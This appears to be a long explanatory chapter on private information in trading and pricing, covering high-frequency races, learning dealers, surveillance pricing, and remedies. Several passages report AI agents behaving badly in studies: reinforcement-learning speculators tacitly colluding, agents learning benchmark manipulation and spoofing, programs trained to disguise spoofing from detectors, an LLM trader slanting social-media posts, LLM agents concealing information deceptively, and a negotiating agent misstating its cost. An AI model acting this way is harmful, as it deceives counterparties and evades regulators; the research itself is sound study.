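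If trading is worth only 4 dollars to the uninformed, they will stay away rather than lose 5. The dealer would then face only informed traders and would have to ask 100 and bid 0. The market would close, as the used-car market does in Akerlof's model.

The dealer also learns from each trade. After selling at 55 dollars, it puts the chance that the asset is worth 100 dollars at 55 per cent, and it then offers to buy at 50 and sell at 59.90. After traders make four purchases in a row, the dealer values the asset at about 69 dollars if 10 per cent of traders are informed, and about 99 if half of them are. Informed traders therefore make prices more accurate as they trade, which shrinks their advantage.

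### Races measured in millionths of a second

A trader can also profit from news that is already public if the dealer hasn't reacted to it yet. Suppose a dealer in New York offers shares in a fund at $100.00, and a jump in a futures contract in Chicago makes them worth $100.03. The dealer's machine sends a cancellation while other firms' machines send orders to buy the shares. The exchange processes these messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If ten firms, including the dealer, are equally fast, the dealer has a one in ten chance of cancelling first and otherwise loses 3 cents a share. A dealer slower than the other firms loses that amount every time.

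Traders call this latency arbitrage, or sniping. The winner doesn't need to know anything the other fast firms don't, because one firm has to come first even if they all see the news at the same moment and use the same equipment. But the fast firms do have private information relative to a slower dealer until that dealer catches up.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured how often trading firms race each other to act on the same price. Ordinary market data don't show these races because they leave out orders and cancellations that arrived too late. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, where two of the three researchers worked, used its legal powers to obtain the London Stock Exchange's complete message records, including the notices sent to firms that were too late. The records contain about 2.2 billion messages and cover shares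 in 350 large companies over 43 trading days between August and October 2015. The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to act on the same share at the same price at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

The working-paper version, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), gives these main estimates:

| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Races per day in the average FTSE 100 share | 537, about one a minute |
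| Most common winning margin | 5 to 10 millionths of a second |
| Share of FTSE 100 trading volume that takes place in races | 22 per cent |
| Average value of a race | about £2 |
| Cost to trading outside races | 0.0053 per cent of its value |
| Annual total, UK shares | about £60 million |
| Annual total, shares worldwide | about $5 billion (range 2.3 to 8.4 billion) |

The margins were so small that in about 4 per cent of races the winner's message reached the exchange after the first loser's, and won because of random delays in the exchange's own systems. In about a fifth of races, the winner lost money, judged by the price one second later.

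The cost to any one investor is small. Someone who trades £10,000 worth of shares outside the races pays about 53 pence, and Aquilina and colleagues say households need not worry about it when planning their savings. A fund that trades £1 billion a year, however, pays about £53,000. Six firms won 82 per cent of the races. In races, they did about 80 per cent of the buying and selling against existing quotes but had posted only 42 per cent of the quotes that were hit, so on balance they took money from everyone else.

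The worldwide figure is much less certain than the London ones because it is extrapolated from nine weeks of trading on a single exchange. It also leaves out bonds, currencies and futures. It counts the winners' gains before expenses, and they spend heavily on microwave links, undersea cables and buildings next to exchanges.

Much of this software is fast but does not learn. A machine racing to trade first may need only a fixed rule, such as buying the fund when the futures contract rises by a certain amount, and some firms build such rules directly into hardware. The London data therefore measure the value of a head start, but not what an AI system could gain by working out something others had missed.

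### Whether fast traders pay their way

The usual defence of fast traders is that they make trading cheaper. A machine can update its quotes constantly at little cost, so it can afford a narrower spread than a human dealer. Aquilina and colleagues accept that the move to electronic markets reduced trading costs, although most of the fall seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before the races reached their present speed. *When AI Trading Agents Compete* (Jafree, Jain and Firoozye, 2025) cites a 2020 study by Baldauf and Mollner in which fast traders anticipated other people's orders and still narrowed spreads. It also cites work suggesting that fast trading makes prices more volatile.

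The London data are consistent with much of this defence. Dealers, even those among the fastest firms, lost money on average when their quotes were hit in races and made a modest profit on other trades. Sniping is therefore one of the costs a dealer has to recover through the spread. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending the races would reduce the cost of trading by 17 per cent. So machines may have made trading much cheaper than it was with human dealers, and different rules could make it cheaper still.

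One such rule is the frequent batch auction, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval and then fills them all at one price. In the fund example, the dealer would have until the end of the interval to cancel. If it didn't, the firms that wanted its shares would have to outbid one another, which would push the price towards 100.03. The 17 per cent saving is a projection, though, because no exchange in the data had made the change, and it would reach investors only if dealers passed it on.

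The study measured only the harm from races, so it doesn't show whether fast traders do more good than harm overall. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) cites a 2018 study by Weller on another harm, which is that algorithmic trading can reduce the amount of information people gather in the first place. An investor who spends months studying a company has less reason to do so if machines detect her first orders and buy before she can place the rest. Several regulators in the UK, the EU and the US had investigated fast trading by 2021, but Aquilina and colleagues found no broad agreement among them on what to do about it.

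### Dealers and speculators that learn

Most evidence on trading systems that learn comes from simulations. Jafree and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a dealer in an artificial share market. The other main trader was an investor that split a large order into small pieces and placed them at regular intervals, as funds do to avoid moving the price. The researchers told the dealer whether the investor was present and whether it was buying or selling.

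That information helped the dealer only when the investor was buying. The dealer's Sharpe ratio, which is its average profit relative to how much that profit varies, rose from about 40 before the investor arrived to 150 while the investor was buying, but fell from 38 to −5 while the investor was selling. The dealer had learned to hold shares whenever the investor was active, which makes money when a large buyer pushes the price up and loses money when a large seller pushes it down.

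The investor didn't seem worse off with the trained, informed dealer in the market. It paid 0.002 per cent more than the starting price when that dealer was present, compared with 0.07 per cent more when it was absent. But adding the dealer changed both the number of dealers and the information in the market, and the investor also traded for only half as long in that case. Jafree and colleagues had no uninformed dealer trained for the same market, so they couldn't tell how much of either side's result came from what the dealer knew.

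A learning dealer can also be the uninformed party. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025) let simple learning algorithms set prices in a market like Glosten and Milgrom's. The algorithms adapted to the presence of informed traders but charged more than the competitive price. Other things equal, their markup was larger when there were no informed traders, because the algorithms' feedback was noisier. Customers of a learning dealer may therefore overpay even when nobody has private information, so a wide spread does not prove that someone has it.

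Informed traders can sometimes earn more by trading less. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at 40 dollars is worth 100, and each share they buy raises the price they both pay by 1 dollar. If each does the best it can given what the other does, they buy 20 shares each, the price reaches 80, and each earns 400 dollars. If they buy only 15 each, the price stops at 70 and each earns 450. The people who sell to them then get 10 dollars less per share, and the price is further from the true value. This restraint is hard to keep up, because either trader could earn 506 dollars by buying 22 shares while the other bought 15.

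Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2023), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that informed speculators trained by reinforcement learning can sustain this kind of restraint without agreement, communication or intent. In their simulations, it made the market less competitive and its prices less efficient. In an opinion column, Brown (2025) objected to calling this collusion, arguing that collusion means a secret agreement, which the paper rules out. The label matters to anyone who wants to bring a competition law case, but it doesn't change how much the less informed traders lose.

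### Creating a false price

An agent can also create private knowledge by moving a price for reasons that only it knows. One target is a benchmark, a published figure, often an average of recent trades, that other contracts refer to. Suppose a firm holds a contract that pays it 1,000 dollars for every dollar by which a benchmark ends the day above 50. If the firm loses 300 dollars by overpaying for shares and this raises the benchmark from 50 to 51 dollars, it gains 700 dollars overall. The other party to the contract loses 1,000 dollars because of a price rise that had nothing to do with the shares' value.

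*Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) simulated a manipulator with outside holdings of this kind, testing both simple fixed strategies and ones learned by deep reinforcement learning. The manipulator did worse on its trades in the market, and the traders' combined gains from those trades fell, but its gain on the outside holdings was larger than that combined loss. The ordinary traders followed simple rules and ignored the benchmark. The harm from the manipulated benchmark therefore falls on people outside the market, who may never see the trades behind it.

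Spoofers mislead other traders in the market by placing orders they don't intend to fill, which makes demand look higher or lower than it is. Cartea (2023) modelled when a learning algorithm will discover spoofing if a firm lets it make its own decisions, and found that conditions on the Nasdaq exchange were favourable. This shows that an algorithm could learn to spoof there, but not that any has. Regulators look for spoofing in order records, which gives spoofers a reason to disguise it. Wang and Wellman (2020), in *Market Manipulation*, trained one program to make manipulative orders resemble an honest dealer's and another to tell them apart. This method produced examples that looked quite different from the original manipulation, and Wang and Wellman suggested using them to train better detectors.

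In simulations by Anri Gu and colleagues (2024), spoofing was much less profitable and did less harm to other traders when there were plenty of genuine orders. An exchange can also protect traders by hiding some of the orders from everyone. In *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman (2018) tested this against spoofers that placed orders to find out what was hidden, and found that the effort and risk outweighed the spoofers' gains. However, hiding orders means that honest traders see less of the market too.

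A trading agent with a language model can mislead people with words too. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) gave a simulated trader control of a language model that posted to a social media feed other traders read. The trader learned to increase its profit by changing how positive or negative the posts were. Here too, Byrd built both the feed and the traders who read it, so the result depends on how strongly those traders react to a post.

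### Language models with private signals

Galanis tested whether language-model agents can trade on private information and work out what others know from their trades. Three agents traded a contract that paid 1 if the answer to a question was yes and 0 if it was no. Each had private signals, and the signals combined revealed the answer. The agents traded with an automated dealer that always quoted a price. If their trades revealed everything they knew, the price would end close to 1 or 0.

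In the median market, the probability of the right answer was almost 1 at the two easiest levels, 0.73 at the third and 0.5 at the hardest, no better than a coin toss. The hardest level required more than two steps of reasoning about what one agent thinks another knows, and most people fail at about the same point. In April 2026, Galanis repeated the test with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They did better at the first three levels but not at the hardest, where they tended to leave the price near 0.5 instead of moving it confidently to the wrong answer.

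Agents that scored higher on a general index of AI capability earned more, and agents earned less when the others in their market were more capable. This fits the idea that better reasoners profit from what others miss, though some of the profit may have come from the automated dealer rather than the other agents.

Agents in some markets could also post public messages, and they wrote private notes to themselves. In 99 per cent of markets, the public messages were on average shorter than the notes and differed from them in content. Galanis calls this hoarding information, but a public message would normally be shorter than private working notes. A separate measure, in which another model judged how much each public message revealed, is better evidence of concealment. By that measure, agents became more deceptive after reading a summary of what had paid off in earlier markets. They planned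 the deception poorly, becoming more truthful in rounds 3, 6 and 9 as if the market were about to close, even when it had several rounds left.

There is still little evidence from actual trading. Galanis cites a 2026 study by Sheng and colleagues, which found that hedge funds using generative AI earned returns 2 to 4 per cent a year higher than other funds, after adjusting for expected returns. But better-run funds may have adopted the technology first, and the figure doesn't show whether the gain came from private information or at whose expense. Ordinary investors may soon have agents too. In May 2026 the US trading platform Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents that trade for them.

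### What carries over to other markets

Glosten and Milgrom's result applies wherever sellers can't tell informed buyers from the rest. If software on a second-hand website buys every underpriced camera within seconds, owners who aren't sure what their cameras are worth will ask for more to be safe, and ordinary buyers will pay the higher price. The harm is as hard to measure in other markets as it is in trading. Someone who loses 53 pence on £10,000 can't see the loss, and the London races came to light only because a regulator could demand records of failed attempts. A shop's records of the prices it showed to people who didn't buy are just as hard for an outsider to get.

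The race exists because the exchange treats time as continuous and processes messages one by one. Filling orders in batches would remove most of the reward for being a few millionths of a second faster. That kind of speed poses no risk to a shopper who haggles with a store's chat agent.

The biggest difference is that private information on an exchange concerns the asset, while in a shop it concerns how much the customer will pay. A dealer on an exchange is afraid of customers who know more than it does. If it could recognise an uninformed trader, it could sell to her at 50 dollars instead of 55 without losing money, and competition would push it to do so. A shop usually knows its product well and wants to learn about the customer. If it recognises her, it may know that she can afford more, so the same ability to identify customers could raise her price.

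## Field studies and investigations: prices, rents and pay

A shop that recognises a customer may learn that she can afford more, but only evidence from real sales can show whether shops then charge more. In 2015 one firm let researchers set prices using facts about its customers and measure the results. Elsewhere, investigators working from outside the companies have found software that could set prices from personal data, and shoppers who saw different prices for the same groceries. But the two best-known US investigations did not link any person's price to that person's own data.

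### Three reasons for two prices

Suppose a taxi app usually charges 20 dollars for a ride across town. If it charges everyone 30 dollars when it rains, the price is following demand. If, on a dry day, it shows 20 dollars to a random half of its customers and 22 to the other half to see how many turn the ride down, it is running a price test. If it charges Ana 30 dollars because her past rides suggest she would pay it, and charges Ben 20 for the same ride at the same moment, it is using personalised pricing.

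A legal summary on Mondaq similarly separates demand-based prices from personalised ones. Airlines and hotels have changed their prices with demand for decades, and this is generally lawful. Nearly all the new bills and inquiries concern prices that depend on who the customer is.

People often confuse the three because all of them result in some people paying more than others. At a US Senate hearing in August 2026, witnesses mentioned a reported 230 per cent rise in an air fare for a customer travelling to a funeral. Fares can also rise because a plane is filling up. To rule that out, an investigator needs to know what someone else would have paid for the same seat at the same moment. If the two prices differ, the investigator still has to find out whether the difference is due to something about the customers or to chance.

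A random test can also lead to personalised prices. If the taxi app records who accepted the ride at 22 dollars, the company can work out what kind of customer accepts higher prices and charge accordingly next month. The clearest experiment on personalised pricing began this way.

### A price for each employer

ZipRecruiter, a US website that matches employers with job seekers, charged small employers 99 dollars a month in 2015. Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, tested other prices on its new customers, mostly firms with fewer than 50 employees and one to three jobs to fill. Before seeing a price, each firm answered questions about itself and the job, such as its state, the type of work and whether it offered medical benefits. Dubé and Misra turned the answers into 133 variables, using only what firms had knowingly typed in and no tracking data.

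In the first experiment, 7,867 firms each saw one of ten randomly assigned prices, from 19 to 399 dollars. Doubling the price from 99 to 199 dollars cut sales by only a quarter. Dubé and Misra then estimated how firms' responses to price varied with their answers, and calculated the most profitable price for each firm. An extra customer costs ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so revenue and profit are nearly the same here. The table gives the model's predictions, averaged over all firms that saw a price, whether or not they bought.

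| Pricing | Price | Firms that buy | Revenue per firm | Buyers' gain per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single price | $327 | 12% | $39.01 | $95 |
| Personalised | $126 to $6,292 | 12% | $46.57 | $71 |
| Personalised, with a cap | $126 to $499 | 13% | $42.21 | $93 |

Personalised prices without a cap would raise ZipRecruiter's profit by 19 per cent over the best single price, and by 86 per cent over its old price of 99 dollars. Most of the gain over the old price needs no personal data. ZipRecruiter could learn from a random test alone that it had been charging everyone too little, and switching to the best single price would raise profit by 55 per cent.

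Personalised prices would reduce the buyers' total gain by 25 per cent. Buyers would lose about 24 dollars per firm and ZipRecruiter would gain less than 8, so the two sides together would be worse off. ZipRecruiter's managers didn't want to charge anyone more than 499 dollars, partly because they feared annoying customers. With that cap, buyers would lose about 2 dollars per firm and ZipRecruiter would gain about 3.

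Dubé and Misra checked the predictions in a second experiment, on 5,315 new small firms. They charged a quarter of the firms the old price of 99 dollars, a quarter 249 dollars, and half a personalised price of up to 499 dollars. Average revenue per firm was 22.57 dollars at the old price, 37.79 at 249 dollars and 41.59 with personalised prices. Personalised prices clearly beat the old price, but their 10 per cent lead over 249 dollars is less certain because it just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.069).

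Because Dubé and Misra assigned the prices at random and the firms paid real money, the experiment shows that a seller can use facts about its customers to raise revenue. The loss to buyers is less certain, because nobody can observe the most a firm would have paid, so Dubé and Misra had to estimate it from their model. The highest prices are also far outside the range they tested.

People arguing for personalised pricing often cite this study's finding that 63 per cent of the firms would pay less than under a single price of 327 dollars. ZipRecruiter never charged that price. No firm's personalised price was below the old price of 99 dollars. After the first experiment, ZipRecruiter raised its price to 249 dollars for everyone, and most firms would have paid more than that under personalised pricing, since half of the personalised prices were above 277 dollars. Dubé and Misra chose 327 dollars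 because they assumed that a maturing company would eventually find its most profitable price. That assumption is reasonable, but ZipRecruiter kept its base price at 249 dollars until at least 2021. Compared with that price, the capped personalised prices reduce the buyers' gain by 11 per cent.

The firms with lower personalised prices tended to be smaller, with about 10 employees compared with 20. Someone who cares more about small firms than large ones might therefore prefer personalised prices even though buyers as a whole lose. Dubé and Misra found that personalised prices score higher than a single price of 327 dollars on two measures of welfare that give extra weight to the buyers who gain least.

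They also calculated what would happen if a privacy law stopped ZipRecruiter from using some of the answers. In several cases buyers as a whole did even worse than when it used all of them, which fits the theoretical result that a seller's partial knowledge can either help or hurt buyers. Under every personalised scheme tested, buyers as a whole still did worse than under the best single price.

A firm that lied about itself to get a lower price would have received CVs from the wrong candidates, because ZipRecruiter also used the firm's answers to choose which CVs to send. Most customers had no way to find out that others paid different prices.

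### Documents from the companies that sell pricing tools

Few sellers would agree to let researchers publish their name and results, as ZipRecruiter did, but a regulator can demand records. In July 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection and competition law, sent legally binding orders to eight companies that offer pricing tools or advice to other businesses. Six months later, the FTC (2025) published its staff's first findings, based on documents from six of them: Mastercard, Accenture, McKinsey, PROS, Bloomreach and Revionics.

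The staff found three kinds of tool. Some recommend prices for a group of stores or a particular buyer. Others sort customers into groups for advertisements and coupons, and the rest control which products a shopper sees first. The tools can draw on location, past purchases, items left in an online basket, and how far down a page someone scrolls. Together, the six companies had at least 250 clients, including grocery, clothing and hardware stores.

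In one of the staff's examples, a pharmacy leaves its regular customers out of a special offer because it expects them to buy anyway. In another, a website that has identified a shopper as a new parent puts more expensive baby thermometers at the top of her search results. She is likely to spend more even if every visitor pays the same price for each thermometer, so a rule that covers only prices would not prevent this.

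All these examples are hypothetical. The FTC said in its press release that it has to aggregate or anonymise what it gets from companies this way. In the same release, its chair, Lina Khan, said retailers "frequently use" people's personal information to set targeted prices. The staff's paper doesn't support so strong a claim, since it reports no price that a store actually set for a real person. The staff wrote that they were still studying the effects on prices, and some of the companies objected to the suggestion that their tools set individual prices. The Mondaq summary goes further than Khan and says the study "confirmed" that surveillance pricing is widespread.

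Ferguson (2025), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that the FTC had rushed to publish before the administration changed, and had issued hypothetical cases instead of robust findings. He had voted for the study and wanted the staff to finish it. He later became the FTC's chairman. According to Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), the Trump administration shelved the study. The FTC's *The Rise of Surveillance Pricing*, published alongside the staff's findings, reviews only public sources, so it doesn't replace the unfinished study.

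Several of the companies told clients that their tools increase revenue by 2 to 5 per cent. These are sales claims, and some of the increase may come from pricing by store or from better advertising, without using personal data. Documents like these can prove what a tool can do and how many businesses bought something from its maker. To prove that personal data changed a price, the agency would need a client's logs of the information that went into the software and the price that came out.

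### The same groceries at five prices

In September 2025, Groundwork Collaborative, an economic think tank, worked with Consumer Reports and the journalism organisation More Perfect Union to test the prices customers saw on Instacart, which takes online orders for supermarkets. In five tests, volunteers filled baskets with the same 18 to 20 items from the same store at the same time, and sent in screenshots before paying. Of the 437 participants, 193 sent usable records.

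About 74 per cent of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13 per cent above the lowest. A dozen eggs from one Safeway store in Washington, DC cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79. The differences partly cancelled out across a basket, so totals varied by about 7 per cent. Everyone shopped at the same time, so changes in demand can't explain the price differences.

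Groundwork Collaborative calculated that such differences could cost a family of four about 1,200 dollars a year. That estimate uses the 7 per cent figure, which is roughly the gap between the highest and lowest totals, so a family would lose that much only if it always got the highest prices and would otherwise have got the lowest. If Instacart assigned prices at random each time, the family would sometimes get the low ones and lose less.

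The volunteers also gave their age, race, gender and income, and in some tests how often they used Instacart. None of these had a statistically meaningful link to the prices they saw. This fits Instacart's reply that it assigned customers to price tests at random and used no personal or demographic data. But the screenshots support that reply only weakly, because each test had about 40 usable records on average, too few to detect a small effect, and Instacart may know things about its customers that the survey didn't ask. A stronger test would use accounts that differ in only one respect, such as past purchases.

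The screenshots prove that shoppers saw different prices at the same moment, but not that any price was based on personal data. Other facts show only that personal data could have been used. In 2022 Instacart bought Eversight, which makes pricing software. Instacart said on its website that retailers could aim offers at customers based on whether they were new or how close they were to a competing store. In its reply, Instacart added that food brands advertising on the platform may use behavioural data to decide who gets a discount. A targeted coupon can have the same effect as a personalised price. If cereal costs 5 dollars and only some shoppers get a 1-dollar coupon, those shoppers pay 4 dollars.

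Even a purely random price test gives the seller private knowledge. Fortune (2025) reported that Instacart's tests were meant to teach retailers what prices customers would pay. The retailers learned how far they could raise the price of eggs, and Instacart told them that shoppers didn't know they were in an experiment.

Some shoppers also saw different discounts on an item with the same selling price. In one test, everyone could buy a bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59. The seller may have been testing whether a larger apparent discount sells more ketchup.

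Instacart stopped the price tests on 22 December 2025, less than two weeks after the results came out. Instacart still lets retailers and brands test different promotions and discounts, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. Reuters had reported on 17 December that the FTC was investigating the pricing technology. The next day, Instacart agreed to refund customers 60 million dollars, but that settlement was about how it advertised free delivery and enrolled people in subscriptions, so it is not evidence about the price tests.

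### Rents based on rivals' secrets

A seller can also use private knowledge about its competitors to charge more. RealPage, a Texas company, makes software that recommends a rent for each flat in a building. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued it. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage unpublished information, including the rents in signed leases and how many of their flats would soon be empty. RealPage used this pooled data to train its models and to calculate each landlord's recommended rents.

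Suppose a landlord with an empty flat is choosing between a rent of 1,900 dollars and one of 2,000. At 1,900, the landlord has a 90 per cent chance of finding a tenant this month. At 2,000, the chance is still 90 per cent if the building next door is full, but only 50 per cent if it has empty flats. A landlord who thinks both are equally likely will ask 1,900, because that brings in 1,710 on average, compared with 1,400 for asking 2,000. But if the landlord's software has data showing that the building next door is full, asking 2,000 brings in 1,800 on average, and the tenant pays 100 dollars a month more. The landlord can charge her more without any information about what she earns or would pay, because the data show how few alternatives she has, which she may not know herself.

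With different numbers, a landlord who learned of empty flats nearby would ask for less. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim studied US apartment buildings and found that landlords with pricing software raised rents more in good times and cut them more in bad ones. They also found signs that these landlords were not simply competing with each other, and estimated that this added about $25 a month to the rent of a flat. That estimate depends on their model of how landlords would have set rents without coordination.

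The Justice Department announced a proposed settlement with RealPage in November 2025. It would bar the software from using competitors' unpublished data to recommend rents, and would let RealPage train its models on such data only once the data is at least a year old. RealPage also agreed to a court-appointed monitor, but didn't admit wrongdoing. Landlords can still use the software and public listings.

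The RealPage case was settled before a court had tested the allegations in the complaint, so it is better evidence of what prosecutors object to than of how much tenants overpaid. It also doesn't make shared software illegal. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, a federal appeals court ruled in August 2025 that competitors' use of the same vendor is not enough to establish collusion, although the result depends on the facts of each case, according to the Mondaq summary.

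### What drivers are offered

Workers can be the uninformed party too. When Uber took a fixed quarter of each fare, a driver who got 15 pounds for a trip could work out that the passenger had paid 20. In many places Uber now calculates the driver's pay separately from the fare. A driver offered 12 pounds for the same trip can't tell what the passenger is paying, while Uber knows both figures. Each time she accepts or refuses a trip, Uber also learns something about the lowest pay she will work for.

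Reuben Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford studied what happened when Uber introduced variable fares and pay in the UK in 2023. They used records of about 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers, who had obtained their own data from the company. Uber's median share of the fare rose from about 25 per cent to 29 per cent, and on some trips it kept more than half. The drivers' average hourly pay, before their costs and after adjusting for inflation, fell from about 22 pounds to 19. Uber disputed the figures.

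Trip records like these are strong evidence of what drivers received and how the fare was divided, but weaker evidence of why pay fell, because the number of drivers and passengers may have changed at the same time and the 258 volunteers may not have been typical. The records also can't show whether Uber based a driver's pay on what it knew about them, since a lower rate for everyone would look much the same. To test for personalised pay, researchers would have to compare what different drivers were offered for the same trip at the same moment, as the Instacart volunteers did with grocery prices.

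The evidence that personal data affects passengers' fares is no more conclusive. Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* describes Uber and Lyft as basing fares on trip length, supply and demand, and waiting times. It treats fares based on a passenger's own record as something the companies could introduce.

### New laws on prices and wages

US states have passed laws against surveillance pricing without waiting for proof of how common it is. The Mondaq summary counts more than 40 bills in over two dozen states. These are the main measures so far:

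| Where | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Makes companies disclose that they used personal data to set a price | In force since 10 November 2025 |
| Maryland | Bans surveillance pricing that raises grocery prices | Signed in 2026 |
| Connecticut | Bans surveillance pricing for groceries | Law before New Jersey's |
| New Jersey | Bans surveillance pricing for groceries | Law since 23 July 2026 |
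| Colorado | Would have banned individual prices and wages based on surveillance data | Vetoed on 2 June 2026 |
| FTC | Asks whether delivery platforms disclose personalised prices | Early notice, 14 April 2026 |

New York requires a prominent notice that reads "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." Groundwork Collaborative points out that a shopper can't learn from the notice which data the company used, or whether it raised or lowered her price. In January 2026 the state's attorney general, Letitia James, said Instacart had put its disclosures on a page that customers could reach only by clicking on fine print. The law still gives investigators a list of companies that admit to using personal data.

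The three grocery bans are narrower than their common name suggests. Maryland's covers only price increases, according to Route Fifty's *Colorado bill to ban surveillance prices, wages vetoed by Gov. Polis* (2026). The American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate power, criticizes it for covering only grocery shops and for having a loophole for customers who consent. New Jersey's law has stronger penalties, since companies can face up to 50,000 dollars per violation and customers can sue for three times their losses.

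Colorado's bill, HB26-1210, was the broadest of these and the only one to cover pay. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For HB26-1210* (2026) describes it as a ban on using surveillance data to set individual prices and wages. A Mondaq summary written before the veto lists browsing histories, income estimates and inferred health conditions among that data. Employers could have based pay only on data about the task, and only if they told the worker clearly in advance. Klamann reported in *Colorado Gov. Jared Polis vetoes 'surveillance pricing' bill prioritized by legislative Democrats* that the bill would have applied to Uber's and Lyft's pay for drivers.

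The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Jared Polis vetoed it on 2 June 2026 (Kim, Tonsager and colleagues, 2026, *Colorado Governor Vetoes Overly Broad Algorithmic Pricing and Wage Setting Bill*). Within the previous year he had also vetoed a bill to restrict rent-setting software, according to FindLaw.

California's legislature also considered a broad ban, AB 446, which originally would have stopped companies from using personal information to set prices. A Senate committee narrowed the bill in 2025 to grocery stores that use such information to raise prices, and its sponsor then postponed it to 2026. In June 2026, Schwartz (2026) was still arguing for a ban in the state in *Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing*, written on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group.

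The FTC's notice of April 2026 is only a first step towards a federal rule. It mainly concerns fees for food and grocery delivery, but the FTC also asks whether platforms tell customers when a price is personalised. Sixteen state attorneys general have since urged the agency to write a separate rule on personalised pricing.

### Whether a ban would cost poorer buyers their discounts

Supporters of a ban argue that shoppers can't protect themselves from a price when they don't know what it depends on. Groundwork Collaborative adds that people can't compare shops or plan a budget if the price depends on who is looking. Comparing shops is a buyer's main defence against a seller that knows the most she would pay, and it is much harder when she can learn little about her own price from a friend's or from last week's.

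Polis accepted that a law could reasonably target unfairly high prices, but he wrote that if he signed this one, "many Coloradans won't get discounts on items they buy". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Veto of HB 26-1210 from Governor Polis* (2026) had urged him to reject the bill, arguing that its definition of surveillance data was too broad. EPIC's *Colorado Governor Vetoes Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2026) replies that the bill exempted a long list of discounts. The exemptions included loyalty programmes and familiar group discounts, such as those for pensioners, but they probably wouldn't have covered a lower price offered to one shopper because software predicted she was about to leave without buying.

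The technology trade association CCIA argues that such discounts help poorer people. It says a store never knows exactly what a customer would pay, so in practice personalised pricing means offering lower prices to customers who seem likely to leave without buying, who often have lower incomes. An article in The Sling responds that if a customer would pay at most 2.65 dollars for a dozen eggs and the store charges her 2.65, she is no better off than if she had kept her money.

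That answer is right if the store knows her limit exactly, but real stores have to guess. If the store guesses 2.40, she gains 25 cents, and if it guesses 2.80, she goes without eggs. Buyers can still do badly when a seller guesses poorly. Dubé and Misra's model was far from perfect, but uncapped prices based on it would still have cost buyers a quarter of their gain, and the price cap helped those buyers much more than the seller's ignorance did.

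The claim about poorer people also holds only if they are the ones who walk away from high prices. A shopper with little money may compare prices carefully, but if she has no car and there is only one store nearby, she may have to pay what it charges. A store that uses personal data to predict who will leave could then charge her more than a richer customer who can drive to a competitor. Smaller customers tended to get lower prices at ZipRecruiter, but they were businesses, not households, so the experiment can't settle how grocery prices would change with income.

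Maryland bans only increases in order to keep discounts. The ban works only if there is a normal price to compare with. Suppose a store raises the shelf price of cereal from 5 dollars to 6 and gives most customers a personal discount of 1 dollar. Customers who get no discount pay a dollar more because of their data, even though the store has used that data only to give discounts. The ketchup with four different "original" prices shows how easily a seller can change the price from which a discount is calculated.

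## Remedies: disclosure, verification and limits on who learns what

Laws against surveillance pricing restrict what a seller may do with facts about a buyer. Other remedies change who has the facts, by having the informed party reveal them, helping both sides learn more, or letting only a third party see them. Economists have worked out the theoretical effects of each, and researchers have tried some on language-model agents.

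### Why silence should give a bad seller away

Suppose sellers offer cameras of quality 1, 2, 3 and 4 in equal numbers, and each level of quality is worth 100 dollars to a buyer. Each seller knows its camera's quality and can either prove it at no cost or keep quiet. If all of them kept quiet, buyers would pay 250 dollars, the value of the average camera. Sellers with quality 4 therefore prove it and get 400. Buyers then know that a silent seller has quality 3 at best and pay only 200, so sellers with quality 3 prove it and get 300. Buyers now pay silent sellers only 150, so sellers with quality 2 prove it and get 200. Only sellers with quality 1 are left, so buyers know that a silent seller has the worst camera and pay 100.

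Economists call this unravelling, and *Simple and Robust Quality Disclosure* (2026) traces it to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. Where it works, it solves Akerlof's used-car problem without any law. But it depends on several assumptions that often don't hold in real markets.

Sellers must be able to prove their claims. Otherwise, every seller claims the highest quality and buyers learn nothing. An unchecked claim can also hinder a deal. In an experiment by Erdogan and colleagues, a seller's agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 had a cost of 22.4 but wrote that an offer of 25 was below its cost. The buyer's agent, which valued the item at 26.6, inferred that the cost was probably above 25 and made a final offer of 26. The seller's agent refused that too, although it would have gained 3.6, and both got nothing.

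Proof must also be cheap. If an inspection costs 60 dollars, sellers with cameras of quality 3 or 4 still pay for one, but sellers with quality 2 don't, because they would be left with 140 dollars, less than the 150 they would get by staying silent. If an inspection costs 160 dollars, nobody pays for one, and all the cameras sell for 250.

Buyers must also know that a silent seller could have proved its quality. Suppose half the sellers at each level have no way to do so. Sellers who could prove quality 1 or 2 then stay silent, because buyers can't tell them from sellers without proof and will pay any silent seller about 217 dollars.

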